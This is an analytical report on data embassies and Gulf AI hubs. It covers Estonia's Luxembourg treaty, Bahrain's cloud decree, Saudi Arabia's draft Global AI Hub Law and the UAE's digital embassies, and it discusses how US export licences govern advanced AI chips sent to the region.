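# Gulf AI Zones and Saudi Arabia's Data Embassy Proposal

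## What a data embassy is and why Gulf states offer to host them

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which some data centres in the country would be subject to the laws of foreign states. The country's technology regulator, CST (2025), presented the draft as a way to get foreign governments and the big cloud and AI companies to host their data in the Kingdom. Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

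A data embassy is a data centre, or a sealed-off part of one, that stands in one country but operates under the law of another. Despite the draft law's title, the idea is not specific to AI. Nick O'Connell, a technology lawyer in the region, points out that AI appears by name only in the title, and he prefers to read the draft as a law about data centres (O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*). CMS adds that the draft would not regulate AI systems. The connection with AI is commercial, because AI needs very large data centres and Gulf states want to own them.

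Suppose a foreign government keeps a copy of its land register, the database that records who owns which plot, on servers near Riyadh. The location of the servers determines who can cut the power and whose army defends the building. The governing law is a separate matter, and determines whether a Saudi judge or a judge in the register's home country decides if a Saudi prosecutor can read it. The choice of operator also matters. If an American cloud company runs the machines, its engineers install the updates and may hold the encryption keys, and American courts can give the company orders.

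Data normally falls under the law of the country where it is stored, so data in Riyadh falls under Saudi law. A data embassy creates an exception to this rule by agreement or statute. It does not by itself change who runs the machines.

### Estonia's copy in Luxembourg

Estonia created the first data embassy as a precaution against a dangerous neighbour. In April 2007 cyberattacks shut down government, bank and media websites in the country. Estonia kept no paper originals of its laws or land register, so destroying the right servers could have destroyed the legal record of who owned what. *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017), published by Microsoft, which took part in the project, quotes the head of Estonia's information system authority as saying that such a small country had to keep some of its data abroad.

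Estonian officials considered easier options first. In 2014 they tested Microsoft's public cloud with the president's website and the State Gazette, which holds the country's official legal texts. Microsoft reported that the migration was technically feasible and largely consistent with Estonian law, but Euronews (2019) reported that it did not give Estonia the level of control it wanted. Officials also considered putting servers in Estonia's existing embassies, but these lacked technical staff, depended on the host city's telecommunications, and did not meet data-centre building standards.

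The remaining option was a dedicated room in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on by treaty in June 2017. A fact sheet from e-Estonia (2020), the Estonian government's promotional service, lists ten datasets to be copied there, including the land register, population register, court files and pension register. Some could be copied in real time and others backed up periodically. Euronews reported that by 2019 Estonia was paying Luxembourg 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year.

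A data embassy may need a new treaty because existing international law protects diplomatic missions, and a room of servers is hard to describe as one. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covers a mission's documents and archives, and *Diplomatic and consular law*, a reference work from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, takes that to include electronic files. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* summarises Jovan Kurbalija's objection that a data vault does not represent a country, negotiate for it or deal with the host society.

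A court might still have read the Convention broadly enough to cover a data embassy. Ian Walden, a professor of communications law, told Microsoft that the text could support the idea, though he doubted it could be enforced. Laura Kask, Estonia's chief legal officer for the project, said her government did not want to be the first to test this in court. Estonia and Luxembourg wrote in the preamble to their treaty that the Convention "is not sufficient to set a legal framework" for hosting data. Luxembourg's ministers told parliament in the memorandum to their approval bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), that the centre is not legally an embassy and that the Convention does not apply to it.

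The bill reproduces the whole treaty, which is short. Its main protections are these:

- **Entry (Article 3).** The premises are "inviolable". No Luxembourg official, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, may enter without Estonia's approval. In a fire or similar emergency the treaty presumes that approval.
- **Physical security (Article 4).** Luxembourg must protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities.
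- **Equipment (Article 5).** The machines and software licences are Estonian assets, immune from every form of legal process.
- **Data (Article 6).** Everything Estonia stores there counts as its state archives, exempt from search and seizure. Estonia may encrypt its communications, which receive the same treatment as a diplomatic mission's.
- **Ending the arrangement (Article 10).** Either side may leave with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify that person, it must guard the archives like its own until a legal representative of Estonia appears.

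The last provision reads as if the drafters had an occupied Estonia in mind, which was after all the case that worried them.

No article of the agreement makes the room Estonian territory or states that Estonian law applies inside it, though Estonian officials have described it in broader terms. The government's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, told Euronews, "It's our territory, our jurisdiction." Article 8 places the agreement itself under international and EU law, with Luxembourg's law filling the gaps, and according to the memorandum, no individual receives any immunity. The agreement mostly lists things Luxembourg may not do. That is nearly enough for a backup, because the original land register stays in Estonia under Estonian law, Estonia owns the machines that hold the copy, and it only needs Luxembourg not to interfere. If Luxembourg breaks the agreement, Estonia can take the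 dispute to three arbitrators. Luxembourg cannot block the case by refusing to appoint one, because the president of the International Court of Justice can then fill the seat.

### Monaco's treaty and Bahrain's statute

Monaco copied the arrangement, signing an agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021. The Gouvernement Princier de Monaco's *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021) explains that the principality is too small to keep a safe backup within its own borders, where one disaster could destroy both copies. Luxembourg's parliament approved the agreement in November 2022. DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022) describes protections that closely follow the Estonian wording, including the ban on entry by police and soldiers.

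Bahrain had already taken a different approach with its 2018 law on cloud services for foreigners. Mogielnicki (2020), in a study of the country's digital economy, describes a small state with large ambitions for digital growth, and the law is part of that programme. Its stated purpose is to encourage foreign parties to use and invest in cloud services in Bahraini data centres, according to the Bahrain Economic Development Board's English translation of *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018), though only the Arabic text is official. Both foreign companies and foreign governments qualify.

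Under section 3, a foreign customer's content is subject to the laws of the customer's home state and the exclusive jurisdiction of that state's courts and authorities. If a cloud provider in Bahrain stored our land register, for example, a judge at home could order the provider to disclose or preserve it. The provider would have to send a copy of the order to Bahrain's attorney general. Once the order was final, Bahraini authorities would have to enforce it on request.

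This goes further than the Luxembourg treaty in one way, since it applies foreign law and has Bahraini officials help carry it out. It also makes the law a poor tool for regulatory arbitrage, or moving an activity to wherever the rules are lighter, because a company that stores its files in Bahrain is still subject to its own country's courts.

In other ways the customer gets much less than Estonia does. The decree covers content but leaves the building, the machines and the provider's staff under Bahraini law, and it does not ban entry to the premises. Because it is a statute, Bahrain can amend it alone. It protects only the states and data centres designated by the Council of Ministers. The Council can remove any of them by regulation, after which the law continues to apply for 120 days, whereas Estonia has two years' notice and an arbitral tribunal. Section 5 preserves any extra protection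 that a treaty might add, so a cautious government could ask for a treaty as well.

### From guest to host

Estonia initiated the data embassy in Luxembourg because it had records to protect, whereas in the Gulf the initiative comes from the hosts. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced the plan at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, according to the law firm Reed Smith. No guest had publicly signed up by then. *Data embassies*, a critical essay (Nighat, 2026), describes Saudi Arabia and Bahrain as "sovereignty-sellers" who have turned a defensive tool into a commodity. The phrase is apt, though Luxembourg also had its own reasons to host. Its ministers told parliament that the Estonian site fitted a national strategy to become a centre of digital trust in Europe and perhaps the world.

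But rents like Estonia's are too small to support an industry. If all 193 members of the United Nations rented space at the price Estonia was paying in 2019, the total would be under 60 million euros a year. Companies are the larger market. Of the three types of hub in the Saudi draft, CST aims one at governments and the other two at major AI and cloud companies that would serve their customers worldwide from the Kingdom.

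Customers of an AI data centre need much more from a host than a promise not to enter the building. Estonia's backup of its land register in Luxembourg can sit untouched for years, and if the room burned down, Estonia would still have the original. An AI data centre has to run all day to be worthwhile, so its users depend on the host for uninterrupted power and connections, and on the operator for everything else.

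Energy is the Gulf's most obvious reason for offering to host data embassies. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* reported in May 2025, citing the property firm Knight Frank, that power in Saudi Arabia cost 20% less than in Britain. In *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, an opinion piece favourable to the plan, the consultant Lina Tayara welcomes the legal clarity that investors would get and adds two further advantages, land and growing access to capital. Part of that capital is the state's. HUMAIN, the company at the centre of the Saudi AI effort, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the country's sovereign wealth fund, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

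These offers reflect a wish to depend less on oil. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) describes the digital economy as central to Saudi plans for growth and public revenue outside oil, and more urgent now that costly mega-projects are reaching their limits and the recent regional conflict is straining the budget. Saudi ambitions have grown. In February 2025, Computer Weekly counted 125 megawatts of planned computing capacity in Riyadh, less than 15% of the UAE's market. By September 2026, the Saudi government was telling companies in Silicon Valley that it planned more than 14 gigawatts, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026). The later figure is over a hundred times larger, but it is a national aspiration, while the earlier one covers only Riyadh.

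Location is harder to weigh. The Gulf lies between Europe, South Asia and East Africa, which suits businesses with users in all three regions. But it is also within range of Iranian drones and missiles, which damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026 (Arab News, *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*, 2026). Many of the Gulf's prospective guests would be moving data somewhere less safe than home, unlike Estonia, which put its copies in a safer country.

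Gulf states offer foreign legal control because cheap power alone does not reassure a customer who fears the host government. In Computer Weekly, Stephen Beard of Knight Frank called the Saudi draft "optically a fantastic move", but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" Jade Masri, an investment adviser in Dubai, was more positive in the same article and expected large savings for multinationals that now have to satisfy different rules in every country. Some also hoped that foreign legal control would make Washington more willing to allow advanced chips into the Kingdom. EnterpriseAM, relaying a Bloomberg report, described data embassies as a possible way for the United States to keep that computing power from China.

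The UAE shares most of these motives and started with a much larger data centre market. It has worked through agreements with individual governments. Computer Weekly mentions data embassy agreements with France and Italy, and Nighat reports that India is exploring one. The main company involved is G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group central to the UAE's AI projects, which sells the idea as a "digital embassy".

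The Emirates also have two decades of experience running zones with their own commercial law. The Dubai International Financial Centre, which dates from 2004, and the younger Abu Dhabi Global Market are financial free zones, where the UAE's federal civil and commercial laws do not apply. Each has its own commercial law modelled on English law and its own English-language courts, but federal criminal law still applies. Foreign banks and investors have used them in large numbers, which is decent evidence that a Gulf government can maintain a separate legal order when it profits from doing so. But the courts are Emirati, so Dubai and Abu Dhabi kept the authority to apply the law they borrowed, whereas a data embassy would give another state authority over the land register. The AI zones now under construction in both countries are sites set aside for AI data centres, and that designation does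 not by itself suspend any law.

Whether the Gulf offer is worth taking depends on three questions. The first is whether the host will keep its legal promise when that becomes inconvenient. The second is whether the site can get advanced chips, and keep getting them, when the United States controls their export. The third is how much control the owner of a land register has if a foreign court has final authority over it, an American company runs the servers, and a Gulf army guards the building.

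## The legal texts: Saudi Arabia's draft law and the UAE's digital embassies

The Saudi draft is only ten pages long and leaves many of its terms to agreements that nobody has signed yet. It defines a hub as a data centre in the Kingdom, or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one. A cloud company therefore could not create a hub by relabelling a few accounts on machines that all its customers share. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) give broadly the same account of the three types:

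| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The guest country | A private operator | A Saudi-incorporated service provider |
| Users | The guest country only | The operator and its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Agreements | Bilateral agreement between the guest country and Saudi Arabia | The same, plus an agreement between the operator and the Saudi authority | Saudi approval of the provider and the foreign state, not necessarily a bilateral agreement |
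| Law and courts | Guest country's law, on the terms of the bilateral agreement | Guest country's law, on the terms of the bilateral agreement | For customers' content, the law and courts of the designated foreign state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
| Immunities | Staff, premises, communications, data and technology, to the extent agreed | Possibly the same, but the wording is unclear | None listed |
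| Entry by Saudi officials | In emergencies | As for a Private Hub, unless the parties agree otherwise | No special limit |

A government that wanted to store its land register near Riyadh would probably choose a Private Hub, which it would run itself under its own law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges" for the staff and the site. As written, this is more than Estonia has in Luxembourg. But each bilateral agreement would define "appropriate", so two governments could get very different protection under the same law.

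Some of the draft's conditions are loosely defined. According to Al Tamimi & Company, a Private Hub must not compromise Saudi Arabia's infrastructure or its digital goals. The government can change those goals at any time. O'Connell gives fire and national emergencies as examples of when Saudi officials may enter. Estonia accepted entry in case of fire, but a national emergency may have nothing to do with the building, and the Saudi government would declare it. A careful guest would define "national emergency" in its agreement.

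Extended Hubs are for companies. If an American cloud company wanted one to serve customers in East Africa, the United States would first have to sign a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia. It would also have to guarantee that the company obeyed the relevant laws and followed international good practice on data protection and cybersecurity. The company would need its own agreement with the Saudi authority. The guarantee may be the biggest obstacle to this type of hub, because it is a lot to ask of a government on behalf of one company.

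It is also unclear what legal protection the company would get in return. CMS says the wording on immunities for Extended Hubs is "not crystal clear". Al Tamimi & Company reads the rules for Private Hubs as applying to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, which would give a commercial data centre something close to diplomatic protection by default. Outside the hub, the operator stays under Saudi law unless it obtains an exemption, so a sales office in Riyadh, for example, would not automatically be protected.

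The Virtual Hub is the type most companies could realistically use, because it does not require a treaty. As under Bahrain's 2018 statute, foreign courts could order the provider to hand over or preserve a customer's content, including software as well as files, and local authorities would help enforce final orders. But the designated foreign state may not have signed any agreement, leaving it with no treaty to invoke if Saudi Arabia ignored its courts.

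### The powers Saudi Arabia keeps

The draft gives Saudi authorities wide power over content in Virtual Hubs. They may act if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing it could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", or interference in another state's internal affairs. Some such power is hard to object to, since any host would want to act without waiting for a foreign court if criminals used a hub to attack hospitals abroad. But the same wording could also cover a news site run by Saudi exiles, or one that annoys a friendly government. The authorities' view must be reasonable, but Saudi officials would be the first to judge whether it is.

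Under a further clause, which covers all three types of hub, nothing in the law may be interpreted as prejudicing the Kingdom's safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. The Council of Ministers, or whoever it delegates, could also end any agreement or cancel any approval to protect safety, national security and sovereignty, or because Saudi Arabia no longer had diplomatic relations with the guest country. O'Connell reads the last ground as covering designated foreign states as well. Saudi Arabia broke off relations with Qatar in June 2017 and restored them in January 2021, so a break in relations is a practical concern, at least for its neighbours.

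The comparison with an embassy is weakest when diplomatic relations break down. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires a host state to respect an embassy's archives even after a break in relations or the start of a war. Under the Saudi draft, a break in relations is grounds for ending the arrangement, and the hub then loses its special status after a fixed period.

Saudi Arabia can fairly answer that no government promises to host a foreign data centre forever. Luxembourg can end Estonia's arrangement without giving a reason, whereas the Saudi Council of Ministers would need one of the listed grounds. However, those grounds can be interpreted broadly, and Luxembourg has to give two years' notice.

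A guest country could protect itself by writing notice and arbitration into its bilateral agreement. A state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, so the guest would have a claim against Saudi Arabia even if the Council of Ministers had acted within the statute. Customers of a Virtual Hub might have only the statute and their contract with the provider to rely on. Ghosh, Wade and Brown argue more generally in *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move* that a data embassy depends on strong international agreements and on the host's commitment to respect them.

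### Leaving within 120 days

The law firms disagree about how long a hub would keep its status after termination. Pinsent Masons reports 120 days for any hub, or longer if the termination notice allows it. Al Tamimi & Company says Article 9 sets two rules. Private and Extended Hubs would keep their status for the period in the bilateral agreement, and Virtual Hubs for a transition period such as 120 days. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* also reports that the period depends on the type of hub. The two-rule reading is more likely to be right, because two firms support it, one of which goes article by article, and because it makes sense for a treaty, where there is one, to set the exit period.

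Only Virtual Hubs have the short deadline. Reed Smith writes "up to 120 days", which would make the figure a maximum, while Pinsent Masons describes it as a minimum. A cautious customer would plan for no more than 120 days.

Suppose a company keeps 50 petabytes in a Virtual Hub and has a link of 100 gigabits per second to its next site. Fifty petabytes is 400 million gigabits, so the copy takes four million seconds, or about 46 days, if the link runs constantly at full capacity. At half capacity it takes 93 days. The company cannot start copying until the next site has storage for the data. It therefore has at most 74 days to find a new data centre, sign a contract and install the storage, or 27 days if the link runs at half capacity.

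When a company moves an AI service out of Saudi Arabia, moving the data is easier than replacing the processors. If it rented the processors from the Saudi provider, it has to leave them behind. Replacements may take months to arrive and may need an American export licence. Users will expect the service to keep running during the move, so for a while the company has to pay for two sites and keep them synchronised.

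A ten-terabyte land register would cross the same link in under 15 minutes. So 120 days is plenty of time to move a set of records, but tight for a large AI service, the kind of customer the Kingdom most wants to attract.

### A German firm in a Virtual Hub

Many lawyers welcomed the draft. Many countries restrict data transfers abroad or require companies to store data domestically, and these rules can be expensive to follow. Ksenia Andreeva, in Morgan Lewis' *Practitioner Perspective* (2025), calls the hubs "an important alternative" to such rules. Nils Rauer, a German lawyer at Pinsent Masons, hopes EU law, including the AI Act and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), could apply in a hub without a complex procedure.

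Companies could not use a Virtual Hub for regulatory arbitrage, because the draft allows only the law of the country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated. For example, if a German company that makes software for reading X-rays wanted to train its next AI model in a hub, the only law available to it would be German law, which includes EU law.

A company could, however, set up a subsidiary in a country with lighter rules and make the subsidiary the hub's customer. The Saudi authority would have to approve that country as a designated foreign state, but nothing in the law firms' accounts suggests that it would refuse a country for having weak rules. A company incorporated in one country and domiciled in another might be able to choose between the two countries' rules without setting up a subsidiary.

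The subsidiary would not help much if the company wanted to sell its software to European hospitals. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are established, and to providers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it. The Act would generally not apply if the company sold the software only outside Europe and nobody used its output in Europe. But that would also be true if the company had trained the model in Munich, so moving to Riyadh gains it almost nothing under this law.

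The same reasoning undercuts some of Rauer's optimism. The AI Act applies based on the product's market, and the GDPR already covers a German company's use of personal data wherever the servers are. Patients' scans sent to a Saudi-incorporated provider would still leave the EU, so the company would normally need the same safeguards as for any other transfer. Saudi Arabia's choice of which law its own courts and officials will respect does not make Riyadh count as Germany under German law. Ghosh and colleagues raise a similar doubt about banks, whose home regulators have rules on outsourcing critical functions. The hub would add protection from Saudi law. A Saudi prosecutor could not simply demand the scans under ordinary Saudi procedure, although the power over harmful content would remain.

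The draft gives the designated state's authorities powers of oversight, investigation and enforcement over customers' content. A German data protection official, for example, could use those powers to demand records from the provider, but would need Saudi cooperation to inspect a site in person. A Saudi "competent authority", which the Council of Ministers has yet to name, would keep a register of hubs and monitor whether they met international standards on security, privacy and lawful conduct. With oversight split between two regulators, each could assume that the other was checking.

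The draft law leaves a wider gap on AI development. One of its stated aims is for foreign governments and companies to "develop and adopt" advanced technologies for peaceful purposes, but the law firms report no rules on how to train or test AI models. Saudi Arabia is writing those rules in a separate policy, the Responsible AI Policy, which went to public consultation in April 2026. According to DGA Group, developers' duties under the policy include registering their systems and undergoing audits.

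It is uncertain whether those duties would apply inside a hub. An AI model is software, so a model in a Virtual Hub would probably count as the customer's content and fall under foreign law. If the customer's home country had no rules on AI development, the developer might then face none unless Saudi Arabia used its reserve powers. This is a more serious version of the arbitrage charge than the German example, because the developer would not need to set up a subsidiary.

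Lawyers have also asked about the connections to the hub. Amrik Sangha, a consultant at the law firm Gateley, told Computer Weekly that large cloud companies need this law to bring data into the Kingdom for AI, but that Saudi Arabia still had to deal with the private fibre-optic cables that would carry foreign data "without monitoring". If the Kingdom monitored the cables, a guest would have to rely on encryption to protect data travelling between the hub and home.

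### The UAE's digital embassies

The UAE is offering governments a similar result by negotiation. In January 2026 G42 announced two products that work together. Its Digital Embassies framework uses agreements between governments to settle in advance whose law applies to the data and systems. G42's subsidiary Core42 runs Greenshield, a set of technical controls on who can log in, how the system handles data, and what records it keeps for auditors. G42 compares the result to a flag that travels with a computing job from one data centre to another.

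G42 presents Greenshield as working across all of Core42's computing clusters, which are in North America and Europe as well as the UAE. But a UAE agreement cannot bind the United States or France, so a government whose data moved to a cluster in either country would need an agreement with that country too.

G42's pitch is mostly about time and money. A government may need years to build its own secure data centres, and G42 offers capacity now. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) reports that the company also pitches digital embassies as a hedge against natural disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries where land and energy cost more.

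Greenshield addresses how to enforce a legal promise on the machines themselves, which the Saudi draft mostly leaves to operators. Good access controls can stop an engineer from opening a file, and good logs can show that someone tried. But Core42 would run the controls meant to protect customers from intrusion, including by its own staff. Much would depend on whether only the customer held the encryption keys, which G42 did not specify in its announcement.

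A bilateral agreement is safer for a guest than a statute alone, but its terms depend on bargaining power and may stay private, whereas anyone could read and criticise the Saudi draft. G42's announcement names no country that has signed and refers only to advancing discussions with partner countries. Computer Weekly mentions earlier UAE agreements with France and Italy without giving their terms.

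The best-documented talks are with India, though they are far from a treaty. During the Emirati president's visit in January 2026, the two leaders told their teams to explore "Digital Embassies" under "mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement*. The Tribune's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* reported that India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, described the idea as a secure repository for data.

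The arrangement under discussion might run both ways. EnterpriseAM's *How it works* describes a plan for mutual data embassies within a wider computing partnership. If each country held some of the other's records, each would have a reason not to interfere with them, since the other could do the same in return. Under Saudi Arabia's draft, only Saudi Arabia would host data, so its guests would not have this leverage unless they negotiated it.

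### Where the Saudi draft stands

Saudi Arabia already has a more conventional way to attract cloud companies. In December 2025 the Cabinet approved rules for four special economic zones, including one for cloud computing, according to Arab News' *Saudi Cabinet approves regulatory frameworks for 4 SEZs* (2025). The zones offer investors tailored incentives and governance, which can make a data centre cheaper and easier to run. But they exist under Saudi law, and the reported approval does not transfer authority over anyone's data to a foreign court. A zone may be enough for a company that mainly wants lower costs, but it would not satisfy a foreign ministry worried about a Saudi search warrant.

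The draft Global AI Hub Law has moved more slowly. The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, and in January 2026 Semafor described the law as not yet enacted. English-language news up to December 2026 carried no report that Saudi Arabia had enacted it or that any state had signed up.

Hubs could not open immediately after enactment. According to Reed Smith, the law would take effect 60 days after publication in the Official Gazette. The Council of Ministers would have to name the competent authority, which would have to approve providers and foreign states before the first Virtual Hub could open. Private and Extended Hubs would also need bilateral agreements. Until then, the draft gives foreign data in the Kingdom no special status, and a customer who wants protection from Saudi law has to get it some other way.

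## The deals and export licences: what US approval allows

A copy of a land register can be stored on ordinary servers, which any government can buy. An AI data centre needs thousands of advanced chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, and the US government controls where those chips go. Its rules also cover chips made abroad if they have a close enough connection to the United States (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). An AI hub near Riyadh would therefore need US permission for its chips, whichever country's law applied inside it.

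### How a licence works

Suppose HUMAIN orders 1,000 Nvidia chips for a data centre in Riyadh. The seller first checks the chips against a control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences. It then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Saudi Arabia is in a group of countries that raise concerns about missile technology. Exporting the most advanced AI chips there requires a licence.

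The seller also has to identify who will receive the chips, who will use them and for what. BIS guidance from May 2026 applies the licence requirement to any firm, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*. A Chinese company could not avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in London.

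BIS normally consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before it decides on a licence. A licence can limit the number of chips and set conditions, such as who may enter the building and what the operator must report. After delivery, exporters must keep records for five years, and American officials can ask to see the chips. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

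BIS can change, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, whereas even a Virtual Hub customer under the Saudi draft might get 120 days' notice. Revocation would block chips that had not yet arrived. It would not remove those already in the building, but the operator would need new permission to replace them.

### The rules since January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the most advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

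The Gulf states went back to the older requirement, under which Saudi Arabia and the UAE still needed licences. Computer Weekly therefore overstated the change when it reported the end of US export controls on the most advanced AI chips. As of July 2026, according to Covington, the government had neither formally repealed the Diffusion Rule nor issued a replacement.

*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. The department made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. HUMAIN's approval covered about 6% of the 600,000 Nvidia chips it had announced plans to buy earlier that day.

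In June 2026 the US Commerce Department extended export controls to some AI models, ordering the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. It is unclear whether the order still applies.

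A Gulf data centre could therefore lose access to the best models even if it keeps the chips to run them. The usual fallback is an open-weight model, which a customer can download and run on its own machines. But Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, which makes these models an awkward choice for a country that has promised Washington it would cut its AI ties with China.

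The largest change for the Gulf came on 10 July 2026, and it applied only to the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the new rule, which moves the country into a more trusted group. Advanced AI chips still need a licence, but BIS exempts these recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
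- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. The licence exemption covers only companies on the list, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, although some press coverage described the chips as licence-free for the whole country. Exporters must confirm that the recipient and every end user are on the list and still carry out their usual sanctions and end-use checks, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).

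Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the rule. As of December 2026, Amazon can send chips to its own data centres in the UAE without a licence, but it needs one to send the same chips to Riyadh.

Under the terms of G42's exemption, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they have not become US companies by 6 April 2027. The rule does not specify whether "U.S. companies" refers to incorporation, ownership or control. Incorporating in Delaware would be easy, but handing control to Americans would be a much larger concession, since the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, controls G42. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors. A US company must also obey US courts, which should matter to any government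 considering storing its records in a G42 digital embassy.

### Whether a data embassy could help obtain chips

Little in export law supports the hope some analysts had in 2025 that the Saudi draft law would help the Kingdom obtain restricted chips. A hub near Riyadh operating under German law would still be in Saudi Arabia, so its chips would need the same licence as any others sent there.

A weaker version of the idea is more plausible. BIS has discretion over licences, and a physically isolated hub with a trusted foreign operator might reassure it that nobody else could use the chips. But the immunities of a Private Hub could make inspections harder, because an American official who wanted to count the chips might need permission from the guest country as well as from Saudi Arabia. The guest country could solve this by agreeing to inspections in advance.

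HUMAIN received its approval while the law was still a draft, and the UAE got its exemption through a wider deal with Washington. Neither needed hub status, though hub status might make a later licence easier to get.

Export law is more likely to restrict data embassies than to be loosened by them. If a foreign government installed its own AI servers in a sealed room in Abu Dhabi, that government would probably count as an end user. Because it is not on the approved list, the supplier would need a licence whatever the two governments had agreed about jurisdiction. If the government only rented computing time from Core42, Core42 would probably remain the end user.

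### What companies have announced and built

The announcements are far larger than the data centres that companies have built so far:

| Project | Announced size | US approval for chips | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | G42 exempt until April 2027 | First phase under construction |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 GW | G42 exempt until April 2027 | First 200 MW due by the end of the year |
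| HUMAIN and Nvidia | 600,000 chips | Up to 35,000 chips | About 27,000 planned in stages from late 2026 |
| HUMAIN and xAI | 500 MW | No separate approval reported | Announced |
| AWS and HUMAIN, first AI Zone | Up to 50 MW | No separate approval reported | Planned by 2028 |

The UAE announced its campus during Donald Trump's visit in May 2025. G42 leads the project, and its American partners in Stargate UAE include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Construction of the $30 billion first phase began that year, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). According to the same report, the UAE would probably spread the later phases across several sites because of the war, although G42 said work was progressing as planned.

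The first 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned campus. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that they were still expected to start operating in 2026. A company press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), described them on 17 November as "supposed to be live this year". By early December, no public report had confirmed that they were running.

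By a rough calculation, the full campus would need around 1.6 million chips. HUMAIN's latest plan with Nvidia pairs about 27,000 chips with up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under its 2025 approval would use about 110 megawatts, little more than half of the first stage's capacity. The July 2026 exemption therefore matters far more to the project than the earlier licence because it sets no limit on the number of chips, and its expiry date matters too.

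Saudi Arabia started later. Nvidia said in May 2025 that it would supply HUMAIN with 18,000 chips, the first stage of a plan to install several hundred thousand within five years. That was a commercial agreement, and US approval came six months later. HUMAIN's October 2026 plan for 27,000 chips fits within the approved number. Installation was due to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027. It is not clear how many chips have arrived.

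AWS, Amazon's cloud business, plans to provide up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia's first AI Zone by 2028, using its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. AWS also planned to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026. If the AI Zone capacity is separate from HUMAIN's 84 megawatts, they total 134 megawatts, less than 1% of the 14 gigawatts the Saudi government described to Silicon Valley.

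### Chinese technology as a condition

G42 began to separate itself from China before the current deals. It gave up Huawei equipment and ended other Chinese partnerships around the time of Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024. The UAE government later agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times.

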